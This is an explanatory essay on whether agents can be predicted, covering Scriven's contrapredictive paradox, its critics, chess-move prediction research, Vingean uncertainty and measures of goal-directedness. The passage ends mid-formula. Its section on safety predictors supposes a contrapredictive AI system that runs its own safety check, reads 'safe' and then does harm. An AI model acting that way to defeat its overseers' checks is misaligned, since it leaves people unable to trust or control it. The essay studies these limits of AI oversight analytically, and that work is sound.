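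3. Vera knows what information her brother is using and can work out everything it implies about her choice before she has to choose.

The second condition has an exact form. Let ūᵢ be the value to her of option i when her brother has predicted it, and let u be the extra value of surprising him. She is contrapredictive if

u > max ūᵢ − min ūᵢ

so that the pleasure of surprising him outweighs any difference between the routes. Suppose the bridge is worth 5 to her, the ferry 3, and a surprise 4. If he predicts the bridge, the bridge gives her 5 and the ferry gives her 3 + 4 = 7, so she takes the ferry. If he predicts the ferry, she gets 3 by taking it and 5 + 4 = 9 by taking the bridge, so she takes the bridge. If a surprise were worth only 1, she would take the bridge even when he predicted it, and the theorem would not apply to her.

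Suppose the brother's information correctly implies that Vera will take the bridge. Vera can draw the same conclusion from the same information, so she knows he predicts the bridge. She would rather surprise him and is able to take the ferry, so she takes it, which contradicts the supposition. The same reasoning rules out a correct prediction of the ferry. So the brother cannot correctly infer her choice from his information, which implies either a false prediction or none at all. Keeping his prediction secret doesn't help, because she can work it out.

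Scriven argues that hearing a correct prediction would not force him to fulfill it, even if the predictor knew everything about him. He supports this with an experiment on himself. Someone announces whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns it the other way. The announcement may be only a guess, but it has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. If he defies ten announcements in a row, the chance that none of them matched is 1 in 1,024.

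The theorem still allows her brother to predict her in some cases, such as when she is wrong about what he knows. She may think he expects her to take the bridge out of habit, and so plan to take the ferry, when he has already read that plan in her diary. Scriven advises anyone with such secret knowledge to save it for when the stakes are high, because acting on it may reveal it.

Her brother can also guess, and if Vera decides by tossing a coin, he will be right half the time. Scriven argues that she can defeat predictions of frequencies as well. If her brother forecasts that she will take the bridge on 70 per cent of days, she can take it on 30 per cent. Swapping the percentages fails if he forecasts 50 per cent, but she could then take the bridge every day. A single journey, however, cannot show that he was wrong to give the bridge an even chance, so a forecaster who gives probabilities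 for one choice is harder to prove wrong than one who names the choice.

Scriven also points out that an agent who wants to be unpredictable gains by adding options, which inventive agents are good at. His example is a Soviet attack on New York or Los Angeles. If the defenders put all their anti-missile weapons in one city, they have a 75 per cent chance of stopping an attack there and an even chance of having chosen the right city, so their chance of success is 0.5 × 0.75 = 37.5 per cent. If the attackers add three more possible targets, the defenders' best chance falls to 0.2 × 0.75 = 15 per cent. The defenders in this example still know that there are five cities, but Scriven advises the attacker to conceal the list of options as well as enlarge it.

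### Who finishes calculating first

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), Lewis and Richardson replied that Scriven relied on an unstated premise. The brother's failure supports Scriven's argument only if he has enough time and computing power to finish his prediction. Otherwise he fails only because he is a poor predictor. Vera must also have enough to finish reproducing his prediction, or she can't contradict it. But each must account for the other's calculations, so how much each needs depends on how much the other can do. Scriven assumed that both could have enough at once. Lewis and Richardson call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it.

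A simple case shows how it can fail. Suppose that the brother, to finish, needs at least one hour more of calculation than Vera has, because he must go through everything she might do and then draw his conclusion. Suppose that Vera likewise needs at least one hour more than he has. If he has b hours and she has v, both can finish only if

b ≥ v + 1 and v ≥ b + 1

Together these imply b ≥ b + 2, which is impossible. If he has ten hours and she has five, he finishes, she doesn't, and he predicts her correctly, but if the times are reversed, he has to guess.

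Lewis and Richardson accept that for every predictor there could be somebody it cannot predict, but they deny that Scriven has found anybody whom no predictor could predict. The first claim does not imply that such a person exists, just as the fact that everyone has a mother does not imply that someone is everyone's mother.

Scriven could rescue the stronger claim by giving Vera unlimited time, so that she can finish calculating before she has to choose. Lewis and Richardson reply that if she can have unlimited time, so can her brother. If either of them finished, the other could eventually finish too, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, they both calculate for ever, which Lewis and Richardson do not accept that anyone could do even in principle.

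They also address the suggestion that the brother work out his prediction and then reverse it. This doesn't help him if Vera has time to finish, because however many times he reverses it, he ends with a final prediction, which she reproduces and contradicts.

### Predictors inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers avoid the race by having the predictor commit itself at a fixed time. At t₁ it must write down 0 or 1 as its prediction P of an action A at the later time t₂. The subject reads P and does the opposite, so A = not-P. But a successful prediction requires P = A, and therefore

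P = not-P

which has no solution. More computing power makes no difference, and the subject doesn't have to calculate anything beyond reversing what it has read. So Lewis and Richardson's objection works against Scriven's version, in which the subject must reproduce a hidden prediction, but not against this one.

Takács describes such a subject, following an example by the philosopher Richard Holton. A superintelligent predictor must forecast whether a red or a blue bulb will light at noon by pressing the button of that colour at 11:59. A circuit detects which button it has pressed and lights the other bulb. Even if the predictor knows every law of nature and every detail of the circuit, it will press the wrong button. Ismael's *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (2019) likewise holds that a device that defies predictions can be built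 in a deterministic world. A few electronic components are enough to produce this kind of unpredictability, so it is not a sign of intelligence or free will.

Rummens and Cuypers distinguish an embedded predictor, which is part of the universe it predicts, from an external one, which is not. If the universe is deterministic, its initial state and laws fix both the embedded predictor's answer and the subject's response, and an external predictor can calculate both. In the bulb example, it can foresee that the machine will press the blue button and that the red bulb will light, because its own forecast does not affect the circuit. The embedded predictor's answer helps to cause the action it is predicting, and the laws of nature do not guarantee that any answer will match the action that follows.

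Rummens and Cuypers use this distinction to correct Scriven, who concluded that complete and true information about a contrapredictive agent would imply nothing about her choice. In a deterministic world, that information would imply her choice, but a predictor inside that world could not derive the choice and announce it without making the prediction false.

A later paper, *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens, 2022), concedes that it is unclear what powers an external predictor has, and that this is probably a good reason to drop the idea. Rummens also notes that even an embedded predictor may have the correct answer stored in its memory, though it can't reveal that answer without making it false. The useful distinction is therefore between forecasts that reach their subject and forecasts that don't. Popper described a "one-way membrane" that would let information through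 to the predictor and nothing back. Rummens and Cuypers say that no such membrane can physically exist, but an astronomer studying Jupiter is close enough to having one for practical purposes.

Takács objects that this overlooks the case in which the predictor and the subject are the same, since nobody can keep a forecast secret from himself. Suppose Peter's brain works as mechanically as a clock, and a computer with complete data about it shows him on a screen what he will decide. Reading the screen changes the state of his brain. The original data and the laws implied decision P, but the data now include his having read P, so a different decision may follow. If he updates the forecast and reads it again, he changes his brain again. Takács concludes that Peter can never predict his own decision, and follows the philosopher Victor Gijsbers in tracing this to the halting problem, a limit on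 what programs can determine about programs. Rummens had already argued against Gijsbers that everything remains decidable in some clear examples of the paradox.

Peter's case shows that a forecast can go out of date when he reads it, but not that it must. Rummens and Cuypers mention someone who hears a prediction that he will help his neighbour fix a shed, sees no good reason not to, and helps. If Peter is like this, then P′ is the same as P, and the forecast stays true. The forecast fails every time only if Peter wants to defy it, or happens to react to every forecast by doing something other than what it predicts.

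### When one agent predicts another

None of these arguments rules out a more powerful outsider predicting an agent exactly. Suppose a firm's program takes ten hours to decide which shares to buy. A rival obtains an exact copy, gives it the same inputs, and runs it on a computer ten times as fast. The rival knows the decision after one hour, nine hours before the firm does. This does not contradict Popper's proof, because the copy produced the result first and the original program did not forecast anything.

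The rival still needs all the inputs. If the program reads the news in its eighth hour, the copy has to guess that news or do without it. Using the forecast may also make it wrong. If the rival buys the shares first, the price rises, and the original program may notice and change its decision. Rummens argues more generally that anyone who uses secret knowledge of what a person will do has to interact with that person or their surroundings, and may reveal the prediction or make it false.

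A weaker predictor does much worse. On a computer ten times slower than the firm's, the copy takes a hundred hours, so the forecast arrives ninety hours after the decision. A shortcut might help, as the formula 2ⁿ spares anyone from counting bacteria one at a time, but we cannot assume one exists. The stronger agent can also avoid being predicted by calculating the weaker one's forecast and doing something else. The weaker predictor may still learn something about the decision, just as the computer had the last digit of its product hours before the rest.

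### A safety predictor that a system could use on itself

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply these ideas to AI in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, which they wrote for a competition held by the funder Open Philanthropy. They argue that the most basic problem in AI safety is to predict whether a system's behaviour will lead to acceptable outcomes, and that appealing to its utility function does not avoid this problem. Let T be the set of acceptable outcomes, for instance all those in which humanity survives. A safety predictor is a fairly simple procedure that determines whether a given system will bring about an outcome in T. They argue that no such procedure exists for a highly intelligent system:

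1. No intelligent system can predict the result of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If there were a safety predictor for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of those deliberations that make outcomes outside T more or less likely.
3. So there can be no such safety predictor.

They use "deliberation" to mean making up one's mind by weighing reasons. They support premise 1 only with the intuition that one has to go through the reasons to find out where they lead. They allow that an outsider with a perfect brain scan might foresee whether someone will choose pasta or ratatouille, but they expect the calculation to take much more work than the choice itself.

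Popper's reasoning supports premise 1 if "the result" means the exact decision. But a safety predictor only has to establish that the decision will lead to something in T. For example, a program might plan delivery routes and reject any that pass a certain school. Before it compares any routes, its designers can prove that the one it chooses will not pass the school, and the program could use the same proof. So premise 1 is false for some features of a decision. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could reply that harm to people is much harder to define and check than a street on a map, which is true, but that difficulty is separate from self-prediction.

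It also isn't obvious that giving a system access to its own safety predictor would cause a contradiction. Scriven's theorem suggests that it could, because a contrapredictive system could run the predictor, read the verdict "safe" and then do harm. But engineers could use a predictor whose only verdicts are "proved safe" and "not proved". A sound predictor would give the contrapredictive system the verdict "not proved", which would remain true whatever the system did next. The drawback is that some harmless systems would also get "not proved", but no system could falsify a "proved safe" verdict that it had correctly received.

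Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum support premise 2 by arguing that a safety predictor must be simpler than the system it examines, and that a sufficiently intelligent system can use any mechanism sufficiently simpler than itself. But to run the predictor on itself, the system would also need its own code. They consider withholding the code, and reply that nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that can never learn its own code.

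Another gap is that a simple procedure can be very slow, like the program that adds bacteria one at a time. If a safety predictor takes a month and the system decides in a minute, the system can't learn its decision in advance by running the predictor on itself. Engineers could still use the predictor, since they can wait a month before switching the system on.

A safety predictor doesn't have to be simple, either. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that it might be more complex than the system, but they worry that it would then be intelligent too and need its own safety predictor. This worry is strongest for the faster copy of the system, because an engineer who runs it has to deal with everything it does while she watches. The worry is weaker for a large program that only checks proofs, which may need an enormous amount of computing but has nothing to deliberate about.

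The argument depends most heavily on its requirement of certainty. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that under a weaker standard, premise 1 would have to be that no intelligent system can predict its own deliberation even with high probability. They reject this version as implausible, since a person can be fairly confident without much thought that she will not have ice cream for dinner. They therefore accept that the argument does not apply to probabilistic safety predictions.

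Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object to such predictions on the basis of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), which states that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. They take this to mean that anything able to control an AI system would have to share its structure, and might be just as dangerous. This seems too strong. A thermostat can keep a room at 20 degrees by responding only to its temperature, without tracking the molecules in the air. A regulator has to track what matters for its task, which may be much less than the whole system.

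They also require any probabilistic method to have a provable margin of error, and know of no reliable method that provides one for systems likely to be generally intelligent. This demand is reasonable given the stakes, but engineers could meet it without any system having to foresee the result of its own deliberation.

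## Vingean uncertainty about a more capable agent

An outsider with an exact copy of an agent and a faster computer can sometimes predict it perfectly. People who worry about advanced AI expect to be in a weaker position, because they would be trying to predict something cleverer than themselves. The American science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge ran into this problem when writing fiction. He never wrote the sequel to his story "Bookworm, Run!", which would have been about the first human with amplified intelligence. When he tried something similar, the editor John Campbell sent him a rejection letter, which Arbital quotes: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author can call a character a genius, but to show the character solving a problem that nobody else could solve, the author has to find the solution first.

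Vinge concluded that once smarter-than-human minds were created, extrapolation would fail and we would no longer understand the world. The computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, quotes two people who thought this went too far. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was fairly confident that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Michael Nielsen argued that we can at least rule out some futures, for instance by using the laws of physics.

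Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI alignment, made a narrower claim than Vinge in a series of blog posts in October 2008. In one of them, *Belief in Intelligence*, he imagines the chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves. He can only guess the move he thinks is best, so in any given position he predicts the same move for both players. But he expects Kasparov to win, so his belief that Kasparov is the better player is a belief about how the game will end.

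Arbital later gave names to these ideas. Vinge's principle, as Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* defines it, is that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. Vingean uncertainty is the state of mind that results. If c is the agent's ability and G is what it wants, then as c rises

max P(action | c) falls, while P(G | c) rises

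where the first term is the probability of whichever action we think most likely, and the second is the probability that the agent gets what it wants. Deep Blue's programmers had to trust its play on this basis, and an agent that designs its own successor would have to do the same, which Arbital calls Vingean reflection.

The second half of the definition, that we become more confident of the outcome, depends on knowing what the agent wants, among other conditions. The first half, that we become less confident of its exact actions, is not quite right. In Yudkowsky's own example, he is no less sure of the next move when Kasparov takes over from Mr. G, because he was already guessing. It is safer to say that we can become more confident of the result without getting better at predicting the moves.

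### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Arbital uses a thought experiment to show how this is possible. Suppose you are playing Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 in 1997, according to *Chess and Informatics*. Before each of its moves, you write down a probability for every legal move. Even if you know nothing about chess, your probabilities can be well calibrated, meaning that moves you rate at 5 per cent happen 5 per cent of the time. For example, if Deep Blue always has twenty legal moves and you give each of them 5 per cent, you will be well calibrated because it plays exactly one of the twenty each time.

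Now suppose you play RandomBlue instead. RandomBlue has no chess knowledge of its own and picks each move at random, using the probabilities you would have assigned to Deep Blue's moves. If you gave a knight move 30 per cent, RandomBlue plays it 30 per cent of the time. Your forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both opponents in every position, but you would still much rather play RandomBlue.

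An example with numbers shows why. Deep Blue can either retreat its queen or sacrifice it. The sacrifice looks like a blunder to you, but you think there is a 10 per cent chance that it works because of some combination you can't see. You put Deep Blue's chances of winning the game as follows:

| | Retreat | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden combination (90 per cent likely) | 80% | 10% |
| Hidden combination (10 per cent likely) | 80% | 95% |

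You trust Deep Blue to find the better move in either case, so you expect it to retreat with 90 per cent probability and sacrifice with 10 per cent. RandomBlue will draw its move with the same probabilities. If RandomBlue makes only this move and Deep Blue then takes over again, you can see the effect of a single move.

If Deep Blue sacrifices its queen, it must have found the combination, and you now think it has a 95 per cent chance of winning. If RandomBlue sacrifices the queen, you have learned nothing about whether there is a combination, so the chance of winning is only

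0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 95% = 18.5%

Before the move, you would have estimated the machine's chance of winning at 81.5 per cent if Deep Blue was choosing and about 74 per cent if RandomBlue was. The surprising move is therefore bad news for you from Deep Blue and very good news from RandomBlue. RandomBlue also takes this kind of risk on every move, so it falls much further behind over a whole game.

In general, the probability that your opponent wins is

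P(win) = Σ P(a) × P(win | a)

where the sum runs over all the moves a. The two players share the same P(a), but P(win | a) differs, because Deep Blue's choice of a move is evidence of what the move is worth. Arbital explains that when Deep Blue plays a move, it has estimated that this move gives a better chance of winning than any other. If you had thought the move unlikely, it is probably much better than you realised.

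A reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that predicting a result without the steps is nothing special, since nobody can calculate a pinball's path but everyone knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another reader pointed out that if you have the probability of every bounce, you can work out that the ball will reach the bottom. But a probability for each of Kasparov's moves is not enough to work out how likely he is to win, because you also need to know that he is choosing them in order to win.

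This gap between the moves and the result exists only because you can't work out all the consequences of a move. In chess, both players see the whole board, and the rules settle whether the queen sacrifice works, so your 10 per cent reflects a calculation you haven't done. If you could see everything that follows from what you know, which philosophers call logical omniscience, you would give the better move 100 per cent, and RandomBlue, drawing from your list, would play it every time. If several moves were equally good, you might not know which one Deep Blue would choose, but the choice wouldn't affect the result, so RandomBlue would still be as strong as Deep Blue.

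That explanation holds for games in which nothing is hidden. In poker, even someone who could calculate perfectly would react differently to a large bet from a player who had looked at his cards than to the same bet from a player who bet at random, because the first bet is evidence about cards that only that player can see. An inventive agent may know things we don't and also see further into what we both know.

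### Forty moves and one result

Suppose you can name Deep Blue's next move half the time, which would be a good performance. If your successes are independent of one another, your chance of naming all of its moves in a forty-move game is

(1/2)⁴⁰ ≈ 9 × 10⁻¹³

or about one in a trillion. Even if you were right 90 per cent of the time, you would get through the whole game without a mistake only about once in 68 attempts. This is also an easier task than predicting the game in advance, since you see the actual position before each forecast.

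The result is much easier to predict. Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings, which run from about 500 for a beginner to 3000 for the best professionals. The rating formula gives a player whose advantage is D points an expected score of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. For an advantage of 800 points, this is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Anyone who knows the two ratings can make this forecast without knowing how the pieces move.

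Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built something very like RandomBlue in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, though for another purpose. They wanted a chess program that plays like a person, so they trained a neural network called Allie on 91 million human games to predict the next move. One version, Allie-Policy, samples each move from its forecast of what a human with the opponent's rating would play. Several versions of Allie, and an older program for comparison, played 7,483 fast games against 2,412 people on the website Lichess.

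Allie-Policy was roughly an even match for players rated below 2100, but it scored only 11.1 per cent against players rated above 2400. It chose its moves by sampling from a forecast of how players of that strength would move. Unlucky sampling can't fully explain the losses, because another version, which always played the move it predicted was most likely for a player rated 2500, still lost 75 per cent of its games against players above 2400. Its top predictions must have been wrong in positions that mattered.

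Zhang and colleagues then gave Allie some ability to look ahead, and had it do more of this in positions where it predicted a human would think for longer. Against opponents rated 2500, this version performed like a player rated 2528, whereas Allie-Policy had performed like one rated 2136. But the share of human moves it predicted correctly across the whole test set rose only from 55.7 to 55.9 per cent. This comparison slightly exaggerates the contrast, because the test set covers players of all levels and looking ahead improved predictions mainly at 2300 and above. Still, it shows that two players can match human moves almost equally often and differ greatly in how often they win.

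### "If you could predict it, you would be as smart"

The usual argument for Vinge's principle is short. Applied to Deep Blue, it has six steps:

1. Suppose that in every position you can name the move Deep Blue will make.
2. You can make that move yourself.
3. Anyone who makes Deep Blue's moves in every position plays as well as Deep Blue.
4. So you can play as well as Deep Blue.
5. But Deep Blue plays better than you can.
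6. So there is at least one position in which you can't name its move.

Yampolskiy turns this into a general proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person. Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions it will take, even if they know its ultimate goals.

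The word "consistently" matters because the argument shows only that you must fail at least once. It sets no limit on how often you can succeed. Somebody who predicted 39 of Deep Blue's 40 moves could still lose if the one she missed was part of the winning combination. Yampolskiy accepts that we can do better than chance at predicting a superintelligence, but the proof doesn't show how much better.

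Yampolskiy also concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. This doesn't follow from his proof, because designers can sometimes rule out a harm without predicting an agent's exact choice, as with the delivery program that never passes the school. He would also need to show that safety always depends on details of behaviour that nobody can foresee.

### How often forecasters name the move

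The argument doesn't rule out partly accurate predictions, so we have to find out by experiment how accurate they can be. Chess suits such experiments because there are records of billions of moves by players of known strength.

In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues trained a network called Maia-3. *Matilda* (2026) describes it as the most accurate current predictor of human chess moves. Maia-3 receives the current position, the seven positions before it and both players' ratings. It predicted the human's move in 57.1 per cent of 884,049 positions from fast online games. The test left out openings, which a network can memorise, and positions where a player was nearly out of time.

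Otter, a smaller network for somewhat slower games, predicted the human's move 55.23 per cent of the time (Kumar S, 2026, *Otter*). This figure is hard to compare with Maia-3's because the two networks were tested on different games. The human's move was among Otter's top five predictions 90.95 per cent of the time, so a forecaster who can't name the move can often narrow it down to a handful. This still isn't much use for predicting a whole game exactly. If successes were independent, Maia-3 would have about one chance in five billion of naming forty moves in a row, and Otter's top five would include all forty only about 2 per cent of the time.

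Some of these failures have nothing to do with the player's superior ability. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) points out that the same amateur won't always make the same move in the same position, so no forecaster could come close to 100 per cent accuracy. Monroe and colleagues find that accuracy seems to level off at around 50 per cent for players of low and middling strength. They explain this by distinguishing uncertainty that no forecaster could remove from uncertainty that a better one could. Weak players have simple ideas but apply them inconsistently, so making the network larger hardly helps. It improves forecasts several times as much for strong players, who are more consistent but whose ideas are harder to follow.

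Vinge's principle is about the uncertainty that a better forecaster could remove. A beginner who moves on a whim may be as hard to predict as a grandmaster, but a stronger forecaster's predictions would improve much more for the grandmaster. This is a problem for Yampolskiy's rule of thumb that our surprise at an agent is roughly proportional to how much more intelligent it is than we are. Maia-3's accuracy at predicting moves drops above a rating of about 2600. Monroe and colleagues leave open whether the highest achievable accuracy also falls at that level, or whether it keeps rising as players become more consistent and the network falls short of it.

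The same study includes a case where the forecaster is clearly much weaker than the player. Leela Chess Zero, one of the world's strongest chess engines, chooses its moves by searching through possible continuations with the help of a neural network. That network had about 100 million parameters in the version that Monroe and colleagues used. They trained networks of 2.5 to 4 million parameters to predict the engine's choices without searching, and these picked its preferred move 56.6 to 58.5 per cent of the time. Perfect accuracy was impossible because Leela's play has an element of chance and some positions have several best moves.

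A small network that can't look ahead predicts a superhuman engine's moves about as often as Maia-3 predicts people's moves. Many chess moves are obvious, such as taking back a piece, which helps explain this result. The engine gains its advantage in the other positions, which are presumably where a weaker forecaster goes wrong. The overall percentage counts every move equally, so it can't show how many of the decisive moves a forecaster missed.

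People can also get better at following a stronger player. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned the game by playing against itself, and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four improved at solving such positions. The group was small, and solving selected positions is easier than foreseeing a whole game. The result fits Vinge's principle rather well, because the grandmasters learned to find AlphaZero's moves by becoming better players themselves. It also suggests that studying a superior agent can help us predict more of its behaviour.

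### Copies, clocks and imitation

The other steps of the argument hold only under certain conditions. Step 5 compares Deep Blue with you alone. If you own a copy of Deep Blue, you can predict its every move, and you can also play as well as it does by making the copy's moves. This doesn't contradict the argument, because you and the copy together are not weaker than Deep Blue. Arbital allows for this by saying that anyone who writes a superhuman chess program gives up the ability to predict its moves "without machine aid".

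A reader of Arbital's page on the principle raised a similar difficulty about time. The reader pointed out that a person could predict Deep Blue's moves exactly by doing all of its calculations by hand. If a program examines a hundred million positions before it moves, a person who spends a minute on each would need about 190 years of nonstop work to predict that move. The reader accepted that this isn't practical but wondered whether a program that only does what we could do, but faster, is more intelligent than we are.

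One response is to count speed as part of ability and compare the two players under the same time limit. Someone who needs 190 years per move doesn't play as well as Deep Blue in a tournament, so step 4 fails and the argument no longer rules out her prediction. Vinge's principle then applies only to predictors who have about as much time as the agent.

Step 2 is easy to accept in chess, where anybody can move a piece to the right square, but it fails for many other activities. A nurse who has assisted at hundreds of operations may know exactly what the surgeon will do next but be unable to do it as well herself. The argument works only for agents whose superiority lies entirely in what they choose to do.

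A predictor may also fail to see that the other agent's choices are better. A comment on the essay *more on predicting agents* gives the example of Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each knows the other's preference and can predict what the other will do, but each thinks their own approach is better and sticks to it. If Alice's way works better, Bob can predict her perfectly and still do worse than she does. He could imitate her, as step 4 says, but he has no reason to think he should.

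Someone who imitates a better player may not know why the moves are good. A student who has studied a grandmaster's games may know that she always answers a certain opening with a certain pawn move, but not what the move achieves. If he knew her move in every position and played it, he would win as often as she does. Whether he would then be "as smart" depends on whether we judge people by the decisions they make or by their ability to work them out. Yampolskiy's proof works only if we judge them by their decisions. If we judge them by their ability to work the decisions out, the student could predict the grandmaster exactly and still be much less intelligent than she is, though it is hard to see how anyone could do this in a game as varied as chess without understanding a great deal of it.

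### Simple and rich domains

Vinge's principle applies only where the predictor doesn't already know the best move. In tic-tac-toe, an attentive adult can learn to play perfectly, so no superintelligence could play better, and step 5 is false. Suppose it is your opponent's turn, you are one move from completing a line, and your opponent can't win on this move. A perfect player will block you, so you know which square it will choose.

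Exact prediction can fail even in tic-tac-toe. All nine opening moves lead to a draw if both sides then play perfectly, so a perfect player might start anywhere. You can be sure of the draw without knowing the first move, as with Vingean uncertainty, but here the move is unpredictable only because the player is indifferent among its options. A RandomBlue that drew its tic-tac-toe moves from your correct forecasts would do exactly as well as the perfect player, since it would choose only among equally good moves.

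Whether a domain is rich depends on who is trying to predict. Computer scientists have solved checkers, in the sense that a program that plays from the starting position can always avoid losing. But checkers is still a rich domain for a person who doesn't have the solution, and a strong opponent will surprise her.

According to Arbital, a domain must also be sufficiently closed before we can rule out surprises from a superior agent. A beginner playing a chess program can't hold all of its possible strategies in mind, so on the board the program is what Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls cognitively uncontainable. But he can be confident that it won't knock the board over. He couldn't be confident of that with an agent that could act outside the game, however simple the game was.

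In a rich domain, an agent can be unpredictable without being more capable than its observer. Yampolskiy quotes an Arbital passage about an AI that is less competent than a human overall but explores strategies humans have trouble thinking about. *more on predicting agents* suggests measuring the relative intelligence of two agents by how well each predicts the other. In one of its examples, an agent's behaviour follows a polynomial, which a predictor can match only if it can represent complex enough polynomials. Suppose an agent answers any number x with x², and the predictor can only fit straight lines. After seeing the agent answer 0 with 0 and 1 with 1, the predictor expects it to answer 2 with 2, but it answers 4. A predictor that could also fit parabolas would be right every time after three observations.

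A commenter objected that on this measure nothing would be smarter than a true random number generator, which no one can predict but which isn't intelligent. The objection seems right. If an unfamiliar system makes a strange move, it may have found something we missed or made a mistake. To tell which is more likely, we need other evidence of how good the system is, such as how often it has won before.

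## What knowing an agent's aims lets one predict

A program that has won most of its games is probably good at chess. To predict that it will win the next one, we also have to assume that it is still trying to win and that it doesn't start from a lost position. In general, an aim supports an outcome prediction only if:

- we are right about what the agent wants;
- the agent is competent in the domain, and uses its competence;
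- the outcome is within its reach.

Suppose a climber hires a mountain guide to get her to a summit by noon. If he wants to get her there by then, has the skill to do it, and has a passable route, she can expect to be there by noon without knowing the route herself. But if he charges by the hour and wants a long day out, he may lead her up expertly and arrive at three. If he has only ever climbed in summer and it is now February, he may do his best and get lost. If an avalanche has swept away the only path, no guide will get her there. Hiring a better guide would protect her against getting lost, but not against the avalanche. Being wrong about the guide's aim would also be more serious, because a better guide is more likely to get what he wants.

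Small doubts about each condition add up. If the climber is 90 per cent sure of the guide's aim, 90 per cent sure that a guide with this aim is competent, and 90 per cent sure that such a guide could reach the summit that day, she can be only about 73 per cent sure (0.9³) that all three conditions hold. The chance of reaching the summit may be a little higher, since the guide could succeed by luck even if one of them fails.

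### From rational action to a lower bound

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a general way of using aims to make predictions. In *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988), he explains that we attribute beliefs and desires to a system and predict that it will do whatever is rational given them. If the guide wants his client to be safe and believes the path is icy, we can predict that he will fit crampons. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* contrasts this with predicting a system from its physics or its design. We rarely think about what our computers are doing physically, for instance, unless something has gone wrong.

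As *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) explains, any object, whatever it is made of, counts as an intentional system if we can usefully predict its behaviour by assuming that it will behave rationally. But to predict a particular action this way, we have to work out what the rational action is, and we often can't do that when the agent is more capable than we are.

Abram Demski, a researcher on AI alignment, describes what is left in that case in *Vingean Agency*. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more, and that she pursues her goals effectively. He can't say what she will do, but he expects it to serve her goals at least as well as the best plan he can think of:

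P(Alice succeeds) ≥ max P(success | b)

where b ranges over the plans Bob can think of. If his best plan for getting some cheese would work 70 per cent of the time, he should give Alice at least a 70 per cent chance of getting it. So Dennett's method gives us an action, while Demski's gives us a lower limit on how well the agent will do.

Bob also doesn't have to track Alice's beliefs separately from his own. If she wants cheese and turns left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left. Demski points out that this kind of agency vanishes once Bob understands more than Alice, because he can then predict her behaviour directly. Demski knows how ants find the food in his house, but usually finds it easier to think of them as creatures that simply find food.

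A reader of the essay noted that the lower limit can fail when Bob has evidence that Alice hasn't seen, because intelligence alone won't always make up for that. If he hid the cheese in a locked drawer, for example, he may know a better plan than any of hers.

### Measuring how well an aim explains behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn Dennett's idea into a number. They count a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by supposing that it pursues that goal. In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. They calculate its "maximum entropy goal-directedness" like this:

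1. Choose a candidate goal, here getting the cheese.
2. For each possible rate of success, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This avoids assuming anything about the mouse except how well it does.
3. Choose whichever of these behaviours best predicts what the mouse does. Here it is going towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time.
4. Take the average logarithm of the probabilities that this prediction gives to the mouse's actual moves, and subtract the score of a forecaster who gives every move the same probability.

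For the mouse, this comes to

(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0, as does any agent that can't affect whether it gets the cheese. But a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its moves are just as easy to predict from the cheese's location. A high score therefore shows that the goal helps explain the behaviour, not that the agent will achieve the goal.

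If we don't know the goal, we can search a set of candidate goals for the one that predicts best, but the result depends heavily on which candidates we include. MacDermott and colleagues note that any agent that always responds the same way to a given situation gets the maximum score for the "goal" of taking exactly the actions it takes. This goal fits the agent's behavior perfectly but doesn't help us predict anything new.

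Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want this piece or any piece, and might want to eat it now or keep it for later. If there are two mice and one moves away from the cheese, it may be trying to mislead its rival or may just have a poor sense of smell. They conclude that a goal-directedness score measures only how well a formal model fits the system.

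A forecaster doesn't always need to know exactly what an agent wants, but the more detailed the prediction, the more precisely the forecaster must know that aim. A shopkeeper can predict whether the cheese will still be on the shelf in the morning without knowing whether a mouse will eat it or store it. He would need to know that to predict whether the mouse will get fatter.

Another difficulty is that an agent may fail because it lacks ability or because it doesn't fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two. They test a language model on the parts of a task, use the results to estimate how well it could do on the whole task, and then calculate

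GD = (R − R₀) / (R_c − R₀)

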